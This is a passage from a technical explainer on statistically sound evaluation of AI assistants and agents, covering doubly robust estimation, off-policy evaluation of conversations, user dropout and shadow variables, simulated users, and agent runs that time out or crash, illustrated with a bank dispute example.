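Because the two errors multiply, small errors produce little bias. Predictions that are four points too high, combined with weights that are 20% too low, give a bias of only 0.8 points. Large errors can make the corrected estimate worse than the uncorrected one. If the bank thinks that its experts labelled a twelfth of the disputes when they actually labelled a quarter, each labelled dispute gets a weight of 30, the correction grows to −15 points, and the estimate falls to 65%. That is ten points too low, while the program's uncorrected estimate was five points too high.

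The two models also tend to fail together, because they use the same recorded features. Suppose half of the deployed disputes are large, the assistant again settles 80% of small disputes and 40% of large ones, and 40 of the 50 labelled disputes are small because the experts avoided large ones. Nobody recorded the amounts. The success rate among labelled disputes is 72%, so an outcome model based on topic predicts 72% for every dispute. The weights are still 1.25 and 10, and the estimate is 81%, which is six points too high even though both models fit the recorded data perfectly. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes a similar point about text, that adjusting only for what a language model can observe corrects only part of the shift.

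The grading program would reduce this error, because it reads the large disputes in the log and marks most of the unsuccessful ones as failures. Using its grades as the predictions gives 76.5%. Good predictions can therefore partly compensate for an unrecorded feature.

A valid confidence interval requires more than an unbiased estimate. Guerdan and colleagues' theorem requires the product of the two models' typical errors to shrink faster than 1/√N_T. With 10,000 target cases, 1/√N_T is 0.01, so as a rough guide, typical errors of 0.1 in both models would be too large. This theorem and the corresponding one by Ulichney and Coston assume that both models approach the truth as the data grow. One correct model is enough to protect the estimate from bias, but if the other stays wrong, neither theorem guarantees a valid interval.

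### Cross-fitting

The derivation treats the models as fixed in advance, but a team usually has to train them on the same labels it uses for the correction. A flexible model could memorize all 450 labels. Its errors on them would then be zero, so the correction would also be zero, and any bias in its predictions for the log would remain.

Cross-fitting prevents this:

1. The team splits the source cases at random into equal groups, often five.
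2. For each group, it trains the outcome model on the other four groups and the weights on those four groups plus the unlabelled target cases.
3. It computes the estimate using the errors in the group it left out.
4. It averages the five estimates.

Every label contributes to both training and correction, but each model is corrected only with labels it wasn't trained on. Song and colleagues call reusing training labels for correction "double-dipping". In their tests on house prices, double-dipping produced confidence intervals that were too narrow and contained the true value too rarely. The original PPI method avoids the problem by assuming that the predictor was trained on other data. A ready-made language-model grader usually meets that condition, unless the team has adjusted the grader's prompt until it agreed with the labelled cases.

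### Persona ratings

Guerdan and colleagues apply the doubly robust estimator to human ratings of AI responses. They estimate the average rating a particular population would give, so x includes the rater's characteristics as well as the conversation. Their predictions are persona ratings, in which a language model receives a description of a rater's gender, race, age and education and rates the response as that person might.

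The outcome model treats the persona rating as one more feature. A persona that always rates one point too high does no harm, because the model learns the relationship between persona and human ratings from the labelled cases.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research*, use AI outputs in the same way. In their pricing study, simulated customers bought a product 30% of the time, compared with 44% for real customers. Such predictions are still useful if real customers buy more often when their simulated counterparts do. Across three market-research applications, the method reduced the human labels needed by 67% to 90%. Lu and colleagues also derive a doubly robust version for labelled samples that don't represent the target. *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) uses a model's probabilities for every possible rating instead of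 a single predicted rating.

### Estimating the weights directly

The standard way to get the weights is to estimate the density ratio and the chance of a label separately, then divide the first by the second. Errors in the two estimates can compound. If the bank estimates a ratio of 3 instead of 2.5 and a labelling chance of 20% instead of 25%, the weight for disputes becomes 15 instead of 10, which is 50% too high, although each estimate is off by only 20%.

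Guerdan and colleagues instead estimate the combined weight in one step, with a method called Riesz loss. They train a neural network to find the function b(x) that minimizes

average over source cases of C × b(x)² − 2 × average over target cases of b(x)

where C is 1 for a labelled case and 0 otherwise. For the bank's disputes, which are 5% of the source as labelled cases and 50% of the target, the expression is 0.05b² − 2 × 0.5b. Its minimum is at b = 0.5/0.05 = 10, the correct weight. The method never divides one uncertain estimate by another.

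### How the persona method performed

Measuring coverage requires data with a known true answer, so the researchers built three test beds. The first was fully synthetic, with 2,500 source and 2,500 target cases. The second used 1,000 real conversations from PRISM, a public collection of chatbot conversations with information about the participants, and helpfulness ratings from 1 to 100. Users in the source conversations had been asked to discuss controversial topics, while the target conversations were unguided. The third used 300 conversations from DICES, a collection in which each conversation has 25 human safety ratings from 1 to 4. The source conversations involved one type of harm, and the target conversations involved several.

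The raters also differed in education. In both semi-synthetic tests, about 65% of the source raters had a college degree, as in DICES, compared with 38% of the target population, as in US census data. The researchers varied the size of the shift, the share of missing ratings and the quality of the persona ratings, and ran 40 trials per setting. The table gives averages over all settings, with errors and interval widths in rating points.

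| Method | PRISM error | PRISM coverage | PRISM width | DICES error | DICES coverage | DICES width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the human ratings | 1.30 | 0% | 1.49 | 0.10 | 0% | 0.07 |
| Weighted human ratings | 25.49 | 0% | 2.62 | 0.17 | 7% | 0.10 |
| PPI++ | 1.03 | 0% | 1.01 | 0.06 | 1% | 0.03 |
| RePPI, which recalibrates the predictions | 0.63 | 66% | 1.36 | 0.04 | 40% | 0.05 |
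| Doubly robust, separate weights | 0.68 | 82% | 1.75 | 0.05 | 32% | 0.06 |
| Doubly robust, direct weights | 0.46 | 93% | 1.68 | 0.02 | 86% | 0.09 |

The doubly robust estimator with direct weights had the smallest error and the best coverage on both datasets, although its coverage was below the nominal 95%, especially on DICES. On the synthetic data, its intervals always contained the true value, so they were wider than necessary. RePPI's intervals contained the true value 56% of the time.

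How the researchers estimated the weights mattered as much as the doubly robust formula. On DICES, the formula with separately estimated weights produced intervals that contained the true value less often than RePPI's did. On PRISM's 100-point scale, weighting without an outcome model was off by 25 points, far worse than not correcting.

The errors being corrected were small, however. The plain average of PRISM's human ratings was off by only 1.3 points on a scale of 1 to 100. Its intervals were so narrow that they never contained the true value, but a 1.3-point error would change few decisions.

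The tests were also partly artificial. GPT-5 generated PRISM's "human" ratings, so only the DICES test used ratings from people. Both tests simulated missing ratings, but in amounts similar to real ones. DICES had excluded 15.4% of its raters for failing attention checks, and 6.9% of PRISM's participants had completed the first survey but rated nothing.

Most of the persona ratings were also simulated, by adding controlled errors to the human ratings. In the tests that varied persona quality, the direct method reached valid coverage on both datasets once the correlation between persona and human ratings was at least 0.65. Personas played by real language models on DICES had lower correlations, from 0.23 for GPT-4o mini to 0.43 for GPT-5. They still gave much better coverage with the direct method than with RePPI, and some did about as well as simulated personas with a correlation of 0.6.

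The researchers also chose a smaller model for the reported results, partly because it improved coverage. A team that doesn't know the true answer can't measure coverage, so it may choose a worse model.

### Tests on hospital records

Ulichney and Coston aim to estimate a fixed prediction model's average loss (a measure of its error) among patients at a new hospital. At the original hospital, outcomes exist only for patients whose doctors ordered a test, and the new hospital has supplied no outcomes.

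They prove that the available data determine this quantity under four assumptions: recorded features explain which patients have labels, there is no concept shift, every kind of source patient has some chance of a label, and no kind of patient is vastly more common in the target than in the source. Let L be the loss for one patient, D be 1 if the patient has a label and 0 otherwise, and μ(x) the expected loss among labelled source patients with features x. Then

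target loss = average over target patients of μ(x) = average over source patients of [q(x)/p(x)] × [D/π(x)] × L

The first form follows in two steps. Without concept shift, target patients have the same expected loss as source patients with the same features. Because recorded features explain the labelling, those source patients have the same expected loss as the labelled ones among them. The second form uses weights alone, and the doubly robust estimator combines both forms. Guerdan and colleagues concurrently derived essentially the same identity for ratings.

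The experiments use eICU, a database of more than 200,000 admissions to intensive care units in the United States. Ulichney and Coston trained a model on 1,095 patients from one hospital with typical demographics and used another 730 from that hospital as source data. Of the three target hospitals, one had younger patients and more African American patients, one had more white patients, and one had older patients. Ulichney and Coston used the patients' real features but simulated the outcomes so that they would know the true loss. About 30% of source patients had labels, and the researchers gradually made labels rarer for older patients, who were at higher risk. They ran each setting 20 times.

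The doubly robust estimator had the least bias at all three target hospitals. An estimator that corrected only for covariate shift overstated the loss, and the error grew as labelling became more selective. One that corrected only for selective labels was about right when the source and target were the same hospital, but biased when they differed. An estimator that weighted for both problems without using an outcome model was also clearly biased.

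The doubly robust estimator's advantage was less clear in total error, which includes random error. Correcting only for covariate shift did about as well at the hospital with younger patients, and correcting only for selective labels did about as well at the one with more white patients. At the hospital with older patients, the uncertainty was too large to tell which method was best. The covariate-shift method was also at a disadvantage because its formula assumes that every source patient has a label. With labels for 30% of patients, its correction would be only about 30% of the right size, even if the labels were missing completely at random.

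A second set of experiments used real outcomes from four laboratory tests, such as markers of heart damage. For one of these markers, the doubly robust estimate of the model's error was well above the uncorrected one at two of the three target hospitals. The choice of method can therefore change the conclusion, but these results don't show which estimate is right, because patients who were never tested have no known outcome.

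Ulichney and Coston then violated each assumption in turn in fully simulated data:

| Violation | What happened |
|---|---|
| An unrecorded factor affects both labelling and outcomes | Every method became more biased. The doubly robust and weighting methods did best under mild and moderate violations, but all did badly under severe ones |
| Concept shift | Every method became more biased, the doubly robust and weighting methods least |
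| No labels at one extreme of the source | The doubly robust estimator stayed unbiased |
| More target cases of a kind that is rare in the source | The doubly robust estimator had the least bias and total error |

The third result is too reassuring for a team with no labels for some kind of case, because the outcome model has to extrapolate to those cases and nothing in the data shows whether it does so correctly. The model may have succeeded here because the researchers removed labels from the low end of the source, while in their related simulations the target lay towards the high end.

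### When the extra work pays off

If the team can still collect labels from deployment, a small random sample is usually better. The bank's 200 random labels gave a standard error of 1.6 points with ordinary PPI, compared with 2.3 points for the doubly robust estimate from 450 unevenly chosen labels. Using the random sample also requires no model of who labelled what, and the estimate remains valid under concept shift.

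When the only differences are between a few recorded groups, post-stratification is enough. If the bank also wants to use its grading program, it can apply PPI to each topic separately and weight the results by the topics' shares of deployment. Both methods are easier to explain and check than a neural network that produces weights.

The doubly robust estimator is most useful when the existing labels are hard to replace (such as hospital outcomes that take months to observe), inputs and labelling both depend on many recorded features, and the team has enough labelled cases to train an outcome model. Dozens of labels are rarely enough, since cross-fitting trains each model on only some of them.

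A team that uses the combined estimate should also report the estimates from the outcome model alone and the weights alone. If these differ by more than chance would explain, at least one model is wrong, and the combined estimate is only as trustworthy as the better of the two. Agreement is weaker evidence that both models are right, because a missing feature can bias both in the same direction, as the unrecorded dispute amounts did. When labels are missing not at random, Song and colleagues found that every method they tested was biased, including the plain average of the labelled cases.

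## Conversations: logged histories and users who leave early

The corrections so far treat each case as one input with one output. In a conversation, later inputs depend partly on the assistant's earlier replies. Users can also leave before there is an outcome to record, and those who leave often differ from those who stay.

### Why another model's history gives the wrong later turns

Suppose a customer tells the bank's old assistant about an unfamiliar charge. The assistant asks for the date, and the customer answers "last Tuesday". The new assistant would have asked for the merchant's name. If the bank uses this logged conversation to test the new assistant's second reply, it tests a reply to a message the customer would not have sent to the new assistant.

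Testing on logged histories also leaves out the effect of the new assistant's own mistakes on its later replies. Suppose its first reply is right 90% of the time, and each later reply is right 90% of the time after a right reply but only 40% after a wrong one. If every earlier reply in the test histories is correct, the assistant scores 90% at every turn. In conversations where the earlier replies are its own, it scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85% on the second turn, 82.5% on the third, and close to 80% on later turns in long conversations.

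Testing on correct histories accurately estimates one quantity, the share of conversations in which every reply is right. A conversation counts toward that share only if all its earlier replies were right, so other histories don't affect it. Over three turns, the true share and the test's estimate are both 0.9³ = 72.9%. Other histories do affect the average quality of replies and whether the customer's problem gets solved. OpenAI's replay of production conversations has a similar limitation because it regenerates only one reply.

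### Fixed transcripts, live users and simulated users

| Method | Who writes the earlier replies | Who writes the user's messages | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript with correct history | A person or another model | A person, in advance | The tested model never faces its own mistakes |
| Transcript with the model's own replies | The tested model | A person, in advance | Later messages may not fit the earlier replies |
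| Live users | The tested model | A person, in response | Samples are small, and recruited people may not act like customers |
| Simulated users | The tested model | A language model, in response | The simulator may not behave like people |

Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues (2025) used correct histories in *CONFETTI*, a benchmark of 109 human-written conversations in which an assistant must call software functions to carry out requests. They argue that a simulator's errors can obscure how good the model is, and that user messages written in advance penalize a model for taking a different route to the goal. Correct histories isolate what the model does at each turn, which helps show where it goes wrong.

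This drawback may explain why Llama 3.1 405B appeared to do better in longer conversations. Alkhouli and colleagues suggest that the correct history may have served as worked examples. By the twelfth user turn, the model has seen 11 turns handled correctly, whereas in deployment some of those replies would contain its own errors. This explanation is uncertain because the group with the longest conversations had just 25 examples, and some other models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did worse after ten user turns.

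*Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) gives more direct evidence by comparing live conversations with the standard test, which supplies questions written in advance and the correct answers to earlier ones. People questioned four models about short passages, producing 1,446 conversations. GraphFlow beat BERT on the standard test, scoring 64.9 to BERT's 63.2 on a measure of word overlap with the reference answer. But BERT did better with live users, answering 82.6% of questions correctly to GraphFlow's 81.0%.

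The mix of questions probably explains part of this reversal. GraphFlow led in both tests on questions the passage could answer. Live users asked more questions the passage couldn't answer, partly because the models' mistakes disrupted the conversation. BERT handled these questions better. The two tests also used different measures of success, so the conversation histories may not account for the whole difference.

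Evaluators can instead put the model's own answers into the history, but the next question may then make no sense. In one example, the questioner asks for a band's first song and then "How did it fare?" If the model failed to name a song, "it" refers to nothing. Li and colleagues checked 100 conversations with the best model and found that 23% of the questions became invalid in this way or a similar one. Scores fell by 6.5 to 15.3 points when the models' own answers replaced the correct ones, but some of that drop comes from invalid questions rather than worse answers. Software that tried to repair the questions caught only 72% of the invalid ones and changed the overall scores by at most 1.4 points.

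### How fast the mismatch can grow

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, give a formal account of the problem. They study the training of dialogue models on fixed histories, but their result holds for any two models. Let εₜ be the difference between the two models' reply probabilities at turn t, summed over all possible replies and averaged over the logged histories. Let Δₜ be the same kind of difference between the histories that the two models have produced by turn t. Conversations start out alike, so Δ₀ = 0. After each turn, the old differences can persist and new ones can join them:

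Δₜ₊₁ ≤ Δₜ + εₜ

Suppose each reply scores between 0 and 1. Scoring the new model on the old model's histories then misstates its total score over H turns by at most the sum of the Δₜ. If ε is the same at every turn, this sum is at most

ε × H(H − 1)/2

The limit therefore grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. If ε is 0.02, which means the models reply differently about one time in 100, the limit is 0.2 out of a possible 5 for five turns, 0.9 out of 10 for ten, and 3.8 out of 20 for twenty. Wang and colleagues prove a similar bound for the difference between two models' total scores in real use.

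These are worst cases. In the example with the 90% and 40% success rates, the gap levelled off at ten points because the assistant often recovered from a mistake. Customers also help it recover by correcting it, for example by saying "no, the other card". The bound is also hard to apply to text. Two language models rarely write the same sentences, so ε is usually close to its maximum of 2 and the bound exceeds any possible error. The bound becomes informative only if the evaluators group replies that have the same effect on the user.

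### Reweighting whole conversations

Importance weights can in principle correct the histories as well as the inputs. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this off-policy evaluation, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions and the data come from a different policy than the one under evaluation. The weight of a logged conversation is

W = product over turns of [new model's probability of the logged reply] / [old model's probability of it]

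with both probabilities conditional on the conversation so far. The user's messages don't appear in the formula because, after the same history, a user is equally likely to send a given message whichever model is running. Those probabilities cancel. The average of W × outcome over the logged conversations is then an unbiased estimate of the new model's average outcome, provided that the old model could have written every reply the new one might write.

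The ratios multiply across turns, which reduces the effective sample size. Suppose that at each turn the old assistant is equally likely to ask a question or give an answer, while the new one asks a question 80% of the time. The ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for a question and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for an answer. The average squared ratio is 1.36 per turn, so each turn divides the effective sample size by 1.36.

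| Turns | Largest possible weight | Effective sample size of 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 7,350 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 2,150 |
| 10 | 110 | 460 |
| 20 | 12,089 | 21 |

This example has only two possible replies per turn. With free text, every token (a word or part of one) contributes a ratio. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) measured these ratios for a model's answers to competition mathematics problems before and after feedback. The logarithm of the ratio averaged 0.13 per token, which is a ratio of about 1.14, and 142 per whole answer, which is a ratio with 62 digits. The paper calls weighting whole answers this way infeasible.

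Several methods reduce the variance, but each has a drawback. According to *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), Precup and colleagues introduced per-decision weighting in 2000. It weights each turn's score only by the ratios up to that turn, since later replies can't affect that score. It doesn't reduce the variance when the only score comes at the end of the conversation, such as whether a dispute was settled. Jiang and Li's 2016 doubly robust version adds predictions of future outcomes, much as the doubly robust estimator does for single cases.

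A cruder remedy is to keep only the current turn's ratio. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this because weights over its 256-step sequences would vary too much. It also clips each ratio to between 0.1 and 10, and accepts the resulting bias. In a conversation, dropping the earlier ratios leaves the old model's histories in place, so the estimate no longer measures how the new model would perform over whole conversations.

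### A health coach evaluated one turn at a time

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) is a small example of this kind of evaluation. Seven students used a health coach based on a language model and rated 280 of its 350 replies. The researchers reduced each reply to two choices: which tool to use, if any, and whether to be concise or detailed. For each choice, they divided its probability under the policy being evaluated by its estimated probability under the original coach. They multiplied the two ratios to get a weight for each turn and clipped the weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them.

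The weights stay manageable because there are only eight combinations of choices and the researchers don't multiply them across turns. They say that their estimates concern single turns, given the conversation so far, and not the long-run value of a policy. A coach that always used tools would have had different conversations, and the log can't show how users would have rated those.

Always using a tool got the highest combined score, 0.304, compared with 0.044 for never using one, but the 95% intervals overlap. Never using a tool did better on the unweighted objective score (0.328 against 0.229) and slightly better on estimated user satisfaction. The order reversed in the combined score because it gave more weight to tool outcomes for users with high health literacy.

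The average also concealed differences between users. For those with low health literacy but high self-confidence, always using tools lowered both the objective score and satisfaction. Ozolcer and Bae conclude that evaluators should report results by subgroup. That is sensible, but the seven users were split into four groups, so at least one group had no more than one person, and this pattern may not hold elsewhere.

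Researchers developed off-policy evaluation for settings where they can't try out the new policy. Landesberg and Narayan point out that with language models, generating new responses is cheap and grading them is expensive. In a conversation, however, only the assistant's turns are cheap to generate, since the user's turns have to come from people or from a simulation of them.

### Users who leave

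Some conversations end too soon even when the users are live and the model writes its own side of the history. Suppose that after the first turn, 60 of 100 conversations are on track and the user is confused in the other 40.

| After turn one | Conversations | Continue | Succeed, of those who continue | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On track | 60 | 90%, or 54 | 90%, or 48.6 | 1/0.9 | 54 |
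| Confused | 40 | 50%, or 20 | 40%, or 8 | 1/0.5 | 16 |

Among the 74 completed conversations, 56.6 succeed, or 76.5%. This overestimates the rate for all 100 because confused users were more likely to leave. Weighting each completed conversation by the inverse of its chance of continuing gives 54 + 16 = 70 successes, or 70%.

Dropout can also make the better of two versions look worse. Suppose 90% of confused users continue with a new version of the assistant, and 40% of those succeed, as before. The new version has 48.6 + 14.4 = 63 successes, compared with 56.6 for the old version. But it has 90 completed conversations, so its success rate among completed conversations is 70%, which is lower than the old version's.

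The 70% figure estimates the share of conversations that would succeed if nobody left, assuming that outcomes are missing at random within each group. That assumption may be wrong, since the most confused users are probably the quickest to give up. If the 20 confused users who left would have succeeded only 10% of the time, the true figure is 54 + 8 + 2 = 64 successes, or 64%. The recorded data are the same in both cases, so the weights still give 70%.

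It would help if the bank recorded how confused each user was in the first turn, because it could then estimate a separate chance of continuing for each level of confusion. In longer conversations, the chances multiply across turns. A user with an 80% chance of continuing at each of five points has a 33% chance of reaching the end and gets a weight of about 3, while a user with a 50% chance at each point gets a weight of 32.

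### Shadow variables

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, deal with dropout that depends on the unseen outcome. Their method needs a shadow variable, something recorded for everyone, including those who leave, that meets two conditions:

- Among people with the same recorded history and the same outcome, it is unrelated to who stays.
- Among people who stay and have the same recorded history, it is related to the outcome.

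Their paper gives an example from a study of children's mental health in Connecticut. Teachers' assessments of some children were missing, perhaps because of what the teachers thought of those children. A parent's separate report predicts the teacher's assessment but probably does not directly affect whether the teacher responds.

For the bank, the shadow variable might be whether it already holds the receipt for a disputed charge, something the customer can't see. Scaled up to 1,000 conversations, the example has 400 with confused users, and we assume the bank holds the receipt in half of those 400.

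| Confused users | Conversations | Stayed and succeeded | Stayed and failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank holds the receipt | 200 | 64 | 48 |
| Bank lacks the receipt | 200 | 16 | 72 |

Let s be the chance of staying for users who would succeed, and f the chance for those who would fail. By the first condition, s and f don't depend on the receipt, so

64/s + 48/f = 200

16/s + 72/f = 200

The solution is s = 0.8 and f = 0.4. The 80 observed successes therefore represent 80/0.8 = 100 users who succeeded or would have if they had stayed. The 320 users who failed or left include 20 of these, and the other 300 failed or would have failed. Adding the 540 successes from conversations that were on track gives 640 in 1,000, or 64%, which is the correct figure.

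Splitting user ratings by topic didn't solve the equivalent problem because each topic added its own unknown response rates. The receipt adds an equation without adding an unknown. The second condition is also necessary because if receipts were unrelated to success, the two equations would be the same, and if the relationship were weak, small chance differences in the counts would change the answer greatly.

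The counts do not confirm the first condition. Suppose holding the receipt makes the conversation go more smoothly, so that 56% of users with the receipt stay, compared with 44% of users without it, regardless of whether they would succeed. The expected counts in the table would be the same, but the true overall success rate would be 69%. The bank would have to defend its choice of shadow variable by arguing about how customers behave.

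Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which people with better outcomes were more likely to drop out. With 1,000 people observed for up to ten steps, the uncorrected estimate was too low by 0.61, about as much as its typical random error. Its 95% intervals contained the true value 82% of the time, compared with 90% for only 500 people, because the wider intervals partly made up for the bias. Both versions of the corrected estimate had almost no bias, and their intervals contained the true value 93% to 94% of the time. The test favored the method because the researchers built a valid shadow variable into the data.

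When dropout depended only on recorded information, the uncorrected estimate was also accurate. It models what happens from each state using every observed step, including steps from people who later leave, whereas an average of completed conversations excludes those people. For the bank, this would be like applying the 90% success rate to all 60 conversations in the first group and the 40% rate to all 40 in the second, which gives 70% instead of the 76.5% from completed conversations alone.

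The researchers also used hospital records of patients with sepsis, about 72% of whom lacked a complete 48-hour record, mostly because they left intensive care early. The shadow variable was the patient's previous score on a scale of consciousness. The correction raised the estimated value of each treatment policy only slightly, by far less than the width of the estimate's interval, and the true values are unknown. For a clearer test, the researchers took 4,490 complete records and deleted parts of them. The estimated value of the doctors' actual treatment was 1.08 with the full data, 0.50 after the deletions without the correction, and 0.99 with it. However, the corrected estimate's interval ran from almost 0 to 2, so a single estimate can be very uncertain even when the correction works on average. None of these tests used conversations, where a convincing shadow variable may be harder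 to find.

### Simulated users who stay too long

A team can use a language model to play the user, which avoids missing outcomes and allows any number of conversations. The results are only as accurate as the simulated behavior. Wang, Yuan and colleagues show that a simulator's errors can accumulate over turns, just as differences between models do.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 user simulators bring the same 165 airline and shopping tasks to the same customer-service agent. The simulators were too cooperative, gave all their information at the start, and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake. On an index of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models weren't consistently better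 simulators.

Success rates with simulated users were sometimes closer to those with people than this suggests. Across tasks grouped by difficulty, the agent's success rate with GPT-4o as the user differed from its rate with people by 9.6 points on average, compared with 8.1 points between groups of people. With GPT-5.1 as the user, the difference from people was 17.2 points. A team therefore needs to check its own simulator against people on the outcome it wants to measure.

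The people in that experiment were paid to pursue an assigned goal, so they had less reason to lose interest than real customers do. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, and 793 of those customers paid. A simulator wrote the customer's next message at several points in 374 of these conversations. Another model then placed the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale from resisting to deciding to buy.

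On average, the simulated messages were 0.09 steps too engaged for customers who eventually bought and 0.40 steps too engaged for those who didn't. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages, while simulated non-buyers resisted in 13.5%. Telling the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient reduced the error for non-buyers to 0.10 steps but made simulated buyers 0.19 steps too reluctant. Chen concludes that the instruction merely moved the error from one group to the other.

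That conclusion seems too strong, because a perfect simulator would show the same pattern. Suppose that after identical conversations, half of the customers will buy and half won't, and that the next message averages 3 on the scale for buyers and 2 for non-buyers. A simulator given only the conversation has no information about which customer it is playing, so it should average 2.5. It will then look half a step too engaged for non-buyers and half a step too reluctant for buyers. The gap between the two groups was about 0.3 steps both with and without the instruction, which fits this explanation. The instruction did change the average error over all customers, from +0.24 to −0.04.

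The ordinary simulator's average error still matters, and it was largest after a sales pitch, when 45% of real customers seemed to be considering a purchase, compared with 75% of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the figures were 4% and 5%. A company that used this simulator to choose its sales agent would probably choose one that was too pushy. The evidence comes from one service in one country and covers only the next message, so it doesn't show how inaccurate a whole simulated conversation would be.

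These findings make it hard to interpret the abandonment rates in *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark based on logs from a Chinese AI assistant. A simulated user continued 1,000 conversations with each of seven assistants and decided after each reply whether to leave. It abandoned only 1.6% to 4.7% of the conversations, although all 1,000 came from sessions in which the real user had given negative feedback. Abandonment was also barely correlated (0.11) with how often an assistant resolved the user's problem.

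With seven assistants, a correlation of 0.11 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.8, so it is weak evidence that people leave for reasons other than an unsolved problem. Six of the seven abandonment rates were between 1.6% and 2.2%, and a simulator that rarely gives up would produce similar results. Hong and colleagues also found that giving simulators examples of real users' messages made the simulators' wording more realistic for 11 of 12 models, but usually not their feedback, such as likes and dislikes. They don't report an abandonment rate for real users to compare with.

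In the bank's example, tests with a simulated user who never leaves can at best show the success rate if everyone stayed, which is 64%. Only 56.6% of the conversations reach a recorded success, because some real users leave early.

### When leaving is a success

People sometimes leave early because things went well. A customer who asks when a branch opens may close the app as soon as the answer appears, and the sepsis patients who left intensive care early were often the healthier ones. Hong and colleagues therefore count an early exit as abandonment only if the simulated user rates progress toward the goal at 1 or 2 out of 5. Claude Opus 4.8 had the most abandonments, 47, but also the most satisfied exits, 152. Counting every early exit as a failure would have counted those 152 against the model.

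Claude also ended two-thirds of its first replies with an offer to do more, and assistants that did this more often had more early exits. The offer may give a satisfied user a natural place to stop, but the researchers caution that the link may partly reflect how the simulator decides to leave. The simulator also supplies the progress ratings, so they don't independently confirm that a user left satisfied.

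The choice makes a large difference to the bank's score. In the example, 26 of the 100 users leave after the first turn. The success rate is 56.6% if all of them failed and 82.6% if all of them got what they came for. If the six users whose conversations were on track left satisfied and the 20 confused users gave up, it is 62.6%.

A log can contain some evidence about which of these is right, such as whether the customer asked the same question again within a few days, phoned the bank, or completed the task in the app. None of these signs is conclusive, since a customer who never returns may have moved to another bank. It is more reliable to follow up with a random sample of the users who left, as the bank could do for its unrated conversations.

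## Agent runs that crash, time out or exhaust their budget

Agent runs also stop early, but usually for technical reasons. A server fails, a program uses too much memory, or the evaluators' time limit expires. Evaluators may drop such runs, rerun them or count them as failures, and this choice can change a score by several points and which of two agents scores higher.

### What ended the run

Suppose the bank builds an agent that investigates disputes by searching transaction records and writing a report. Its runs can end early or without a grade for five kinds of reasons.

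| Cause | Example | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside fault | The cloud provider loses the machine | The outcome is missing |
| Limit that the agent's own choices triggered | The agent loads ten years of transactions at once and runs out of memory | A failure, if the limit also applies in deployment |
| Malformed output | The agent requests a search in a format that the software can't read | A failure of the agent, or of its fit with the software |
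| Fixed budget | The run reaches its 50th step | A failure or a censored run, depending on the estimand |
| Missing grade | The agent finishes, but the grading program crashes | The outcome exists, but nobody has recorded it |

The error message often doesn't identify the cause of a crash. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) describes a statistics task in which some models first install a large set of standard data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the system kills the run before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit, so the crash results from the agent's choice. But a momentary spike in memory use can also kill a run that was going well, and the log may show the same error.

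Malformed output can be just as hard to attribute. In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on 24 tasks such as booking trips and matching invoices. A small NVIDIA Nemotron model ended 64 of its 72 runs by replying with text instead of calling a tool. In 60 of those runs, the text was a tool call in a format that the serving software's parser didn't recognize. The same parser successfully read 202 of the model's 277 replies. The model completed none of the 24 tasks in their basic form, but it might have done better with a different parser. Zhu and colleagues kept the scores, as their rules required, but say these results mainly reflect compatibility between the model and the parser.

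A missing grade can even be recorded as a pass. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. In one task, a broken build left the grading program without the correct answer, so it passed outputs it should have failed. After the repair, the task's pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%.

### Success within the budget and eventual success

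Whether a run that exhausts a fixed budget has a missing outcome depends on the estimand. If the estimand is success within the budget, the run is an observed failure. If it is eventual success, meaning the share of tasks the agent would complete if it could continue, the run is censored.

Suppose the bank's agent investigates 100 disputes with a limit of one hour each. It resolves 50 correctly, gets 20 wrong and runs out of time on 30. Its success rate within the budget is 50%. Its eventual success rate could be anything from 50% to 80%. To narrow that range, the bank could let ten of the 30, chosen at random, run to completion. If four succeed, the estimated eventual success rate is 50% + 30% × 0.4 = 62%, though ten runs give only a rough figure. Dropping the 30 unfinished runs gives 50/70 = 71.4%, which is not a sound estimate of either rate.

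The two estimands can lead to different conclusions about the same software. Buchanan and colleagues compared harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and run it step by step. With the standard time limits, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher in the company's own harness, Codex, than in a simpler one called Terminus-2. When the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long, most of that gap disappeared. For GPT 5.4 mini, a gap of 30 points shrank to five. Codex therefore seems to make these models much faster but only slightly more capable. The first comparison is more useful to a customer who needs an answer within the hour, and the second to one who can leave the agent running overnight.

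A run that times out can still be a success, even under the first estimand, because the agent may have finished the work and still be checking it when time runs out. Terminal-Bench grades whatever state the agent leaves behind, and Buchanan and colleagues found that 11.8% of the timed-out runs they examined had passed. At that rate, a bank that marked its 30 unfinished investigations as failures without grading them would miss three or four successes.

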